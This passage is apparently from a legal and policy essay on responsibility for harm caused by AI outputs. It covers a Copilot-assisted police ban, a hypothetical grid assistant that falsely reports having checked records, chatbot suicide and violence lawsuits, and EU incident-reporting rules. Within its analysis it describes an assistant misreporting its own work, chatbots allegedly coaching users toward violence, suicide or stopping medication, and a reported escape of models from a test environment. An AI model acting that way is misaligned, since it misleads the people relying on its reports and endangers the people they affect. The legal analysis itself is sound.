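Copilot may have had more influence through its output about Amsterdam. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about the disorder there also came from a Copilot query. On 10 October, six days before the decision, the "gold" commander, who had overall charge of the operation, wrote to the chair that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities and that people had been thrown into the river. The committee attributes some of the letter's questionable information to an AI search but doesn't specify which parts. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one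 person, a Maccabi supporter, had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

Officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke thought the commanders would still have had them in mind when they decided what to recommend. He concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing view, had affected the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it presented them.

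People also produced false claims without AI. The document for 24 October gave the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam as 5,000, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Nobody corrected this number either, so the force's failure to check its material was not specific to AI.

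Nothing in these records suggests misuse, and Cooke found no evidence of malign intent by individual officers. The intelligence manager plausibly over-relied on Copilot, but it is much less clear that anyone further along the chain did. A commander who repeats what a colleague wrote in an email is relying on the colleague, and may not know that an AI system was involved.

Guildford himself did not know at first that the match had come from an AI search. He denied it to the committee on 1 December, and on 6 January he said that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in writing six days later. The committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". On the scale of four states of mind, that is a finding of carelessness about what he told Parliament, not about the ban.

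The intelligence manager's state of mind is harder to classify. The committee had evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, but someone can break a rule about software without knowing that an answer may be false. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced in August 2026 that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for ‘gross misconduct’*, the staff member allegedly used AI to find the inaccurate information, and one of the officers allegedly failed to ensure it was accurate. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

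### Would one change have prevented the harm?

Harm that an AI system causes by misleading one operator is rarely structural, because a single change could usually have prevented it. In the grid case, an honest reply from the assistant or a lock on the breaker would have been enough.

Facts about staffing can weaken this conclusion. Suppose the company has cut the control room from three operators to one, who handles forty switching requests in a shift. If she opened every record, she would fall behind, and her supervisor would replace her with someone faster. A more honest assistant wouldn't help much. It would tell her that it had not checked the record, but she would have no time to check it herself, so she would energise the line knowing the risk.

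The death isn't structural yet, because the lock would still save the worker. But suppose the company hires its line crews from the cheapest contractor and pays by the job, so crews leave the locks off to save time. Now a careful operator would be removed from the desk, an honest assistant would be overruled, and a new lock would stay in the van. Each change would fail on its own because of another part of the arrangement, so it would be reasonable to call the death structural.

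Even then, a sceptic could reply that one manager might have hired a second operator. Whether this objection succeeds depends on why the manager didn't. If the manager was simply indifferent, one person's decision would have prevented the death. But if a company with two operators would have lost its contract to a rival with one, a better manager would have faced the same choice. So it helps to ask whether a different act would have prevented the harm, and whether a different person in the same job would have been likely to choose it. Shah and colleagues' definition omits the second question, and without it almost no harm that follows from somebody's decision could be structural.

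In the police case, the answer depends on which harm an investigator has in mind. One person with a fixture list could have removed the false sentence about West Ham, so that harm was not structural. The ban is harder to classify, because a more accurate model probably would not have prevented it. Without Copilot, the police would still have had intelligence that some local people were talking about arming themselves, and a remark by Dutch police that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed this remark to the committee, but explained that it referred to disorder by both Maccabi supporters and locals.

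A different recommendation from the police probably would have changed the outcome. The committee calls their input the "main driver" of the decision, and Cooke thought they had presented their case so forcefully that the group had little or no option but to accept it. If the test is applied strictly, the ban was not structural, because the commanders could have kept to their original plan. It is less certain that other commanders in the same posts would have done so, because they would have faced the same lack of opposition. Cooke wanted the force to challenge the recommendation more internally, and the committee thought the group was not equipped to challenge police evidence when a decision had wider political consequences.

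The case for a structural explanation is stronger for the risk of similar errors across police forces, which disciplining one intelligence manager would do little to reduce. In October 2026, the IOPC warned that staff who believe they are doing the right thing could commit misconduct with AI because they don't understand what their force allows. It was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI and knew of others that forces were handling themselves.

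A national rule might do more. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) summarises the inspectorate's final report, which recommends that intelligence prepared with AI be quality-checked, that members of safety advisory groups declare any use of AI tools, and that a person always verify the output. In Birmingham, a declaration in the first email would have told the silver commander that the West Ham match came from Copilot. But the intelligence manager would have had to admit to using a tool without authorisation.

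## Who is legally responsible when the last act was human

A police conduct inquiry determines who broke a rule. After the grid death, a civil court would have to decide who should compensate the worker's family, and every other defendant could argue that it was the operator who energised the line. Whether that argument succeeds depends on long-established law about people whose acts come between a wrong and its result.

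### When a human act breaks the chain

A claimant first has to prove factual cause, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. In the grid case, the assistant's false claim passes this test, and so do the company's procedure, the missing lock and the operator's own act. If the skipped record was out of date and listed the line as clear anyway, the false claim fails the test. The developer then has a good defence, even if its assistant often behaves badly.

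Almost any event has many factual causes, so courts also require the harm to be a foreseeable result of what the defendant did wrong. American lawyers call this requirement proximate cause. A defendant can still escape liability if there was a superseding cause, a later act so independent that courts treat it as the legal cause of the harm in place of the defendant's conduct.

In a classic account, *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a voluntary act, meaning one that is free, deliberate and informed, breaks the chain of causation. The operator who took reasonable care acted freely and deliberately, but she was uninformed on the one point that mattered, so her act does not break the chain. The act of the operator who wanted the worker dead does break it. Operators who were careless or accepted a known risk fall in between, and in their cases American courts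 mostly ask whether such conduct was foreseeable.

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that many courts follow, another person's act does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. This holds even if the act is itself negligent or criminal. The supplier of an assistant that reports whether lines are clear would have trouble calling operators' reliance unforeseeable, because the assistant is useful only if they act on its reports.

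Another rule in the *Restatement* fits the grid even more closely. A person who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when someone reasonably relies on it. This includes harm to third parties whom the speaker should expect the relying person's action to endanger. But a court could apply this rule only if it treated the assistant's answer as a statement by a person or company.

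In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this. The award was a few hundred dollars and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a chatbot's answer can be simple to attribute to a deployer that puts the chatbot on its own website. It is harder to attribute the answer to a developer that never dealt with the customer.

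Courts have traditionally applied a separate rule to suicide, often treating it as a superseding cause, with exceptions such as when the defendant had custody of the person. Several of the suits against AI companies concern suicides, and their outcomes depend heavily on whether judges keep to that rule.

### The deceived person as an instrument

The criminal law doctrine of innocent agency treats a person who is deceived into causing harm as the deceiver's instrument. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left it on the mantelpiece, where her own small child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the child knew what was in the bottle.

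The grid death also involves a false statement, an innocent person who acts on it and a victim. But innocent agency transfers guilt from the deceived person to the deceiver, which is impossible when the deceiver is a computer program. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, someone who causes an innocent person's conduct is accountable for it only if they had the state of mind that the crime requires. The assistant is not a legal person, so no court can charge it, even with proof that it met Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of deception.

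A prosecutor could try to hold the developer responsible instead of the assistant, but the doctrine of innocent agency would apply only if the developer had intended the harm. If an engineer had trained the assistant to lie in order to kill the worker, both the assistant and the operator would be the engineer's instruments. The same is true of an attacker who tampers with the maintenance records. If the developer's raters had carelessly rewarded confident reports, the developer would not have intended anyone's death, so prosecutors would have to turn to offences based on negligence or recklessness. Innocent agency therefore works mainly where a person intended the harm, and those cases are the easiest to classify.

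Civil law can apply part of the idea even when no one intended harm. If the operator acted because of a false statement, pointing to her act is a weak defense for whoever is legally responsible for that statement.

### What each side gains from a label

Calling a harm "misuse" suits the developer because it shifts responsibility to the user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. When his parents sued OpenAI, the company pleaded that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, and cited its terms of use. This sense of "misuse" is much looser than Shah and colleagues', since it can cover any use that the company's rules forbid. The defence is weaker than it sounds, because under product law, manufacturers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse.

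Calling the harm an "accident" helps a developer or deployer that wants to argue about whether it took enough care. The word doesn't excuse anyone by itself, as Shah told Krueger, but it shifts the dispute to what the company knew and which precautions were reasonable. A developer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the fault given the state of the art.

Calling the harm "misalignment" helps the claimant, and also a deployer that wants the developer to pay. The closest legal concept is a design defect. Under the American Law Institute's later *Restatement (Third)*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Without having to prove what the assistant "knew", the grid family could argue that the developer should have rewarded it for saying it had checked something only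 when the software log confirmed the check.

Claimants take a risk if they say that the system had aims of its own, because the stranger the aim, the easier it is for the developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

A developer can still be sued over a model's design if the model misleads users in only some sessions. Product law distinguishes design defects from manufacturing defects, in which one item departs from the intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. A false claim that appears in 10% of sessions resembles a manufacturing defect. But if every session runs the same model, the 10% rate is a result of the design, and a court can ask whether a different design would have had a lower rate.

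| Label | Party it suits | Argument | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Developer, sometimes the deployer | The user's conduct caused the harm | The developer could have foreseen that conduct |
| Accident | Developer and deployer | They took reasonable care, or nobody could have discovered the fault | The fault was known and a precaution was cheap |
| Misalignment | Claimant, or a deployer suing the developer | Training or design built in the tendency | No safer design was available, or the claim is about words and not a product |

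### *Gavalas v. Google*

Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, on 4 March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son Jonathan. The complaint runs to 42 pages, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. It accuses Google of knowingly designing a product that exploits emotional vulnerability to keep people engaged, and of failing to intervene in the seven weeks before Jonathan died on 2 October 2025. No court has tested the father's account of those weeks or his allegations about Gemini.

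He alleges that Gemini drew his son into a delusion and then gave him "missions". In the most serious one, according to Fortune (2026), Gemini guided Jonathan to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport and to destroy all records and witnesses. The plan depended on a truck that never came. Court Watch reports that when Jonathan told Gemini this, it allegedly declared the mission compromised and called it off, saying that the Department of Homeland Security had detected him. Jonathan then drove home.

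Gemini allegedly sent Jonathan on more missions. Money 105.5's *Lawsuit* reports that Gemini claimed to have proof of a federal investigation into him and called his father a "foreign intelligence asset". It also allegedly sent him back to the airport to retrieve what he believed was his captive AI wife. When these missions failed too, according to the complaint, Gemini persuaded him to kill himself. He died three days after the drive home from the airport.

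A Google spokesperson said that Gemini had made clear to Jonathan that it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The spokesperson added that Google designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm.

That answer could support the defences that Google took reasonable precautions and that Jonathan had been told that Gemini was an AI, which would make his acts better informed and so more likely to break the chain of causation. But the crisis referrals could also help his father's case. If Gemini repeatedly produced them, something in the system was responding to signs of danger, and a jury might ask why the conversation continued. The jury would also have to decide how much a reminder that Gemini is an AI could help someone who believed he had an AI wife.

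Nobody was hurt at the airport, so no stranger has a claim for injury there. The first three links of the chain (output, belief and act) were allegedly present, and the complaint attributes the lack of harm to the absence of the truck. If that is right, Google avoided a harder case only by luck. Had a driver died, Google could have argued that the death resulted from an adult's deliberate attack. The driver's family would have answered that Jonathan acted on a false belief that Gemini had supplied. Under the *Restatement* rule, much would depend on whether violence by a deluded user was one of the hazards that made Gemini's design negligent.

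The father argues that it was. He alleges that Google designed Gemini to "maintain narrative immersion at all costs", and a chatbot designed that way would continue a violent story like any other. Google could reply that very few people who hear such a story pick up a weapon.

This theory does not fit the word "misalignment" neatly. Shah and colleagues require misalignment to involve a reason that the system's designers would not endorse, but the father says that the designers chose immersion. If he is right, anyone applying the taxonomy has to separate the immersion the designers wanted from how far Gemini took it. A court can skip that step, because a dangerous design counts against the company at least as much if it was deliberate as if it was unintended.

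AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists a first case management conference for 2 June 2026 before Judge Virginia K. DeMarchi. This is the latest reported step in the case, and it does not determine liability.

### Words or product?

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on several of these points in an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. The court ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss on 21 May 2025. At that stage a judge takes the claimant's allegations as true, so the court decided what Garcia could try to prove but made no findings about what happened.

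The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and the order cites cases in which video games allegedly inspired players to stab or kill people. It contrasts these with a case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app allegedly distracted a driver who then hit the claimant. The last act there was also human, but the complaint was about how the app worked rather than any idea it conveyed, so the app counted as a product.

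The judge drew the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, such as the failure to confirm users' ages or the programming of characters with human mannerisms, but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within the app. The judge accepted that conversations may have ultimately caused the harm, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

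The grid assistant's answer is hard to classify under this distinction. "The line is clear" is information, like a sentence in a book, but "I checked the record" describes something the software itself did, and it never did it. A careful lawyer for the family would plead the missing lookup and the empty screen, and mention the false sentence only as their result.

On negligence, the defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and therefore no duty to prevent his suicide. Garcia conceded that they had no physical custody of him. The judge still found a duty, because Florida law imposes one on anybody whose activity creates a foreseeable risk that they can control. The ruling makes it harder to defend such a case simply by arguing that the last act was the victim's own.

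The order also covered failure to warn, which is not the proximate cause of an injury if the claimant already knew of the product's risks. A grid operator would therefore have a weaker failure-to-warn claim if her colleagues had already told her about invented checks.

Garcia's case could still have failed on free speech grounds. In their motion to dismiss, quoted by the think tank AEI, the defendants argued that courts had consistently rejected claims over speech alleged to have caused a minor's suicide or homicide. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins might give claimants false hope. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI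 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), they had 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

### A victim who never used the chatbot, and a patient who did

In the Connecticut case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed a third party, his mother Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast* lists the suit as a negligence and wrongful death claim filed in December 2025.

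This case resembles what *Gavalas* would have been if the truck had come. An intentional killing is the traditional example of a superseding cause, so OpenAI's argument about the last act is stronger here than in a suicide case. Its argument about the victim's own conduct is weaker, because the claim does not depend on anything she typed.

Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 27 October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o, an older model that ChatGPT still offered at the time, drew up a schedule that took their daughter off her epilepsy medication in about 25 days. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, they are suing for negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence, and no court has ruled on the claims.

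The New York Times reviewed Wan's chat history and found that she expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times, and that ChatGPT sometimes reassured her. If the count is accurate, it matters for foreseeability, because OpenAI could hardly say that nothing in the conversation had pointed to the danger. Wan allegedly hid the plan from her doctors, which would normally count as fault on her part, but her parents say that ChatGPT encouraged her to hide it. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* adds that the chatbot reportedly praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug.

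The complaint bases an unusual argument about design on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The Spec does not let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but its guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* quotes the family's conclusion that the defendants "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The comparison gives a court an alternative design to consider without requiring a theory of what GPT-4o believed or wanted. It isn't conclusive, because a ban on helping people quit medication could also stop a chatbot from explaining why they shouldn't. OpenAI had not answered in court when the article was published, but it had publicly called the case heartbreaking and stressed that ChatGPT is no substitute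 for medical care.

In *Florida v. OpenAI*, the claimant is a state rather than a bereaved family. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) cites a Reuters report that eight states had filed separate suits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users, including teenagers. A state that relies on consumer-protection law can often challenge a deceptive or unfair practice itself. The last human act then matters less, because the state may not have to prove that a particular conversation led to a death.

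In *Starbuck v. Google*, the alleged harm came from readers believing false statements. Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, accuses Google's AI of inventing crimes and accusations against him, and Google does not claim that the statements are true. As evidence that other people saw them, he cites the AI's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the AI a habitual fabricator and then rely on what it said. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026), a Delaware judge let the case go forward in July 2026 because at that stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. The grid family could similarly plead the assistant's later statement that it had not checked, though the software log would be far better evidence at trial.

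| Case | Who acted on the output | Who suffered the harm | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gavalas v. Google* | Jonathan Gavalas | He did | First case conference set for 2 June 2026 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Sewell Setzer III | He did | Settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| Adams estate's suit against OpenAI | Her son | Suzanne Adams | Filed in December 2025 |
| Wan suit against OpenAI | Bowen Wan | She did | Filed on 27 October 2026, with no ruling |
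| *Starbuck v. Google* | People who read the statements | Robby Starbuck | Motion to dismiss denied in July 2026 |

### The European rule on third parties

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) has an explicit rule for harm with more than one cause. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. Under a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products.

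Under Article 13, a company's liability is not reduced because a third party's act or omission also caused the damage, but it may be reduced or removed if the injured person was at fault. The operator in the grid case is a third party, so the worker's family could claim the full amount from a liable manufacturer even if the operator was careless. In the Wan case, the person who acted was also the person who died, so if the same rules applied, a court could reduce the award for her own fault. The result depends on who was hurt, and the test does not use the labels misuse, accident and misalignment.

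The article applies only where a defect also caused the damage, and a manufacturer can still argue that the operator's act was the sole cause. Article 10 helps claimants by requiring courts to presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Courts must also presume that the defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.

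A further presumption in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers cases that are too complex to prove in the ordinary way. In such cases, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The directive's recitals (explanatory paragraphs) give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A family would therefore not need the probes and retraining experiments that a confident finding of misalignment requires. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

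The recitals also weaken the arguments that usually go with "misuse" and "accident". Foreseeable use includes misuse "that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, but this is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time rather than by what the company knew. False claims of completed work are a familiar fault, so a developer would struggle to use that defence for the grid assistant.

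A developer's better argument may be that the directive does not cover information. Its recitals exclude the content of digital files, such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the 1985 rules in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, rather than two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is no different. A claimant could reply that an AI system is software that produces the advice by running, and that the recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The claimant's reading seems better for an assistant whose job is to look things up, but the directive's wording does not settle the question.

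The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage and certain losses of property and data. It does not cover pure economic loss or discrimination, so the excluded football fans would have no claim under rules like these, even if a link between Copilot's output and the ban in Birmingham were proven.

### California and the autonomous machine

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a different defence. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, which the bill created, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and says that some developers had tried to make this argument.

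The ban does little for someone hurt through a human intermediary. A developer in the grid case has no reason to say that the assistant acted autonomously, because a person operated the switch. It would argue that the person caused the death, and the statute expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of anyone else. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

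The word "used" could also cover the operator. If the family sued her, she could not argue in her defense that the assistant caused the harm by itself. She could still show that she had no reason to doubt the assistant and that her employer or the developer was more at fault.

A developer can also gain more by blaming the operator in California than under the European directive. California generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of non-economic losses, such as the loss of a father's companionship, so each percentage point of fault that a jury assigns to the operator instead of the developer can reduce what the developer pays for those losses.

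### A gap, or a crumple zone

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. Nobody, including the manufacturer, fully predicts or controls a machine that learns and changes its behaviour in use. He concluded that in some cases no one can justly be blamed.

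Madeleine Clare Elish described the reverse in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts stressed the operators' errors over the design of the systems they used.

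Prosecutors faced a choice of this kind after the 2018 Uber crash. They found no basis for criminal charges against the company, although its engineers had disabled the emergency braking. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Because she was at fault, the case is a less clear example than one in which the operator took every reasonable precaution.

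The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone can describe the same case. If nobody can show why the assistant claimed to have checked, the operator tends to be blamed, because the operator's act is on record while the developer's responsibility looks uncertain. Calling the harm an accident helps create the gap by suggesting that nobody was to blame. Calling it misuse, in the old sense of overreliance, puts the operator in the crumple zone.

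The usual reply to Matthias is that developers and deployers remain responsible because, although they don't control each answer, they control the decisions around it. A developer decides how to train a model, how to test it and whether to release it. The grid company decided to accept one answer as proof that a line was clear. Courts can judge those decisions under negligence law, and no-fault product liability doesn't require a bad decision at all. Owners of dangerous animals have long had to pay for injuries they couldn't predict or prevent when the animal bit.

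I find no need to deny the gap entirely: this reply is persuasive about compensation and less so about blame.

Under no-fault liability, the victim's family receives compensation without a finding that anyone did wrong, but criminal courts still cannot convict anyone if everyone involved took reasonable care.

Even compensation may not come from the party with the most control. In most American states, workers' compensation replaces an employee's right to sue an employer for negligence. If the dead man worked for the grid company, his family would receive fixed benefits from it and would usually have to sue someone else for full damages. The most likely defendant would then be the developer, which had no control over the lock, even though the grid company deployed the system and contributed to every step that led to the death.

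## Which rules apply under each label

Compensation comes after a death, but regulators try to prevent deaths by banning some AI practices and making developers assess certain risks before release. They also require reports when something goes wrong, so that they learn of deaths quickly. Several of these rules apply only to disasters, so testing them requires a larger version of the grid example.

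Suppose the operator works at a regional control centre in winter and wants to disconnect a transmission line for repairs. She asks the assistant whether the backup line is in service. It replies that it checked the records and that the backup is carrying power. In fact, it never opened the records, and the backup is down. She disconnects the first line, and the overload destroys two large transformers. The region has no power for five days, and sixty people die, mostly in unheated homes or because medical equipment stopped. Assume that a large company trained the model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so all the laws discussed below cover it.

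### Europe's ban on deceptive techniques

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act bans a short list of practices outright. Article 5(1)(a), in *Chapter II*, covers AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that all of these conditions must be met and that the practice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

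Much of this fits the blackout. The operator could not make an informed decision because the one fact she needed was false, and an honest answer would have stopped her. The word "effect" means that investigators don't have to show that anybody meant to distort her behaviour. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, and the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for wording that included the effect.

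Recital 29, an explanatory paragraph that the European Commission publishes with the Act, repeats the reference to both objective and effect. It adds that the company need not have intended significant harm. It also says that it may not be possible to presume an intention to distort when the distortion comes from external factors beyond the company's control. An out-of-date maintenance record that someone else keeps could be such a factor, but a system's habit of claiming to have made checks is internal to the system. This distinction is close to the one between extrinsic and intrinsic reasons.

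The condition about effects does not require intent, but the condition about techniques may still require it for deceptive techniques. That depends on whether "purposefully" modifies "deceptive" as well as "manipulative", and the sentence could be read either way. The recital supports the reading that does not require intent for deception, since its wording is "other manipulative or deceptive techniques", without the adverb.

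Either reading requires a technique. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices treat the technique and the effect under separate headings, so a bad effect is not enough without a technique. The guidelines do accept that a system can learn to manipulate people without any human wanting it to, for example because manipulation earned good ratings in training. The prosecution has an argument that there was a technique if raters taught the grid assistant to say it had made checks. But it seems strange to call one unexplained false sentence a technique if there is no other evidence.

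The phrase "objective, or the effect" removes the need to prove an aim, but it doesn't turn every consequential falsehood into a prohibited practice. The blackout is an unclear case, and the evidence about training that would settle whether it was misalignment would also settle whether the ban covers it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies to deployers as well as providers (the Act's word for companies that put a system on the market), so the grid company could also be liable. A company that kept using the assistant after learning that it invented checks would find it harder to claim that the effect was unexpected.

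### Reporting harm that passed through a person

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, such as a person's death or the "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The definition does not mention techniques or purposes.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) illustrates "indirectly" with examples of harm that occurs through human decisions. In one, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed. The malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The law firm Freshfields likewise concludes that an output can trigger a report when it leads to harm through a human decision, provided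 that people used the system as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, concludes in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* that the Commission envisions a broad scope. The blackout follows the same pattern as the medical example, with a maintenance record in place of the image and an operator in place of the physician.

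The draft's definition of "malfunction" also makes the assistant's motives irrelevant. A system malfunctions if one of its functions does not perform as intended, or if it performs worse than the provider's technical documentation states. An assistant that was supposed to open the record and didn't has malfunctioned, whether or not it was scheming. If the record was out of date and the assistant reported it accurately, the assistant worked as intended, and the draft would probably not require a report. This definition separates the two cases about as well as the intrinsic-reason test does, and an investigator can apply it using only a software log.

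The draft is less generous about human error, excluding harm due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The operator who took reasonable care made no unexpected error, since she believed the kind of answer that the assistant exists to give. The case of the careless operator, who overlooked an empty list of files, is probably not excluded either, because the Commission's example counts even though the physician might have caught the mistake by studying the image. The case of the operator who knew that the assistant invented checks and took the risk anyway is much harder to decide. The case of an operator who wanted the blackout is excluded.

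European law on medical devices covers such mistakes more directly. Its definition of an incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, includes "use-error due to ergonomic features", and a screen that hides the list of opened files is such a feature. If the AI Act used the same phrase, nobody would need to debate whether the operator's mistake was expected.

Providers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it. The limit is 10 days after a death and 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The two-day limit probably applies here, even though power came back after five days, because the Commission treats the destruction of specialised equipment that isn't readily available, such as the ruined transformers, as a sign of irreversibility. The provider also has to investigate, and until it has informed the authorities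 it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Otherwise, a developer that quickly retrained the assistant could erase the best evidence of why the assistant claimed to have checked.

These rules apply only to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists critical infrastructure among eight areas where a system's intended purpose can make it high-risk, and the provider is responsible for describing that purpose. For electricity supply, the category covers safety components. A vendor that sells the assistant to control rooms for checking lines would struggle to deny that it is a safety component, but one that sells it for office work could argue that the grid company chose the dangerous use. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it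 high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so the grid company might be the one that has to report the blackout.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, also changed the dates. According to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, the rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. In August 2026 the bank still listed the guidance on incident reporting as a draft. Since Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, a blackout this winter would probably not trigger it.

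Even later, an AI regulator might never receive a report of the deaths. Under paragraph 9 of *Article 73*, providers of some systems who already have equivalent reporting duties need to notify AI authorities only of breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. If the energy sector's rules counted as equivalent, the report would go to the energy regulator, which might classify it as a power cut.

The developer already has a separate duty under Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations, and the developer here used ten times that many. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The reporting duty is the EU rule most likely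 to apply to the blackout today, but it depends on the developer finding out what happened in a customer's control room.

OpenAI has already disclosed an incident to the AI Office. In July 2026 its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that incident reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. The blackout is an easier case in one respect, because it involves deaths, which are on the list of harms.

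### Loss of control and harmful manipulation

Developers of such models can show that they meet their duties by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Two of them, attacks with weapons of mass destruction and cyber offence, are unrelated to the blackout, but the other two seem more relevant.

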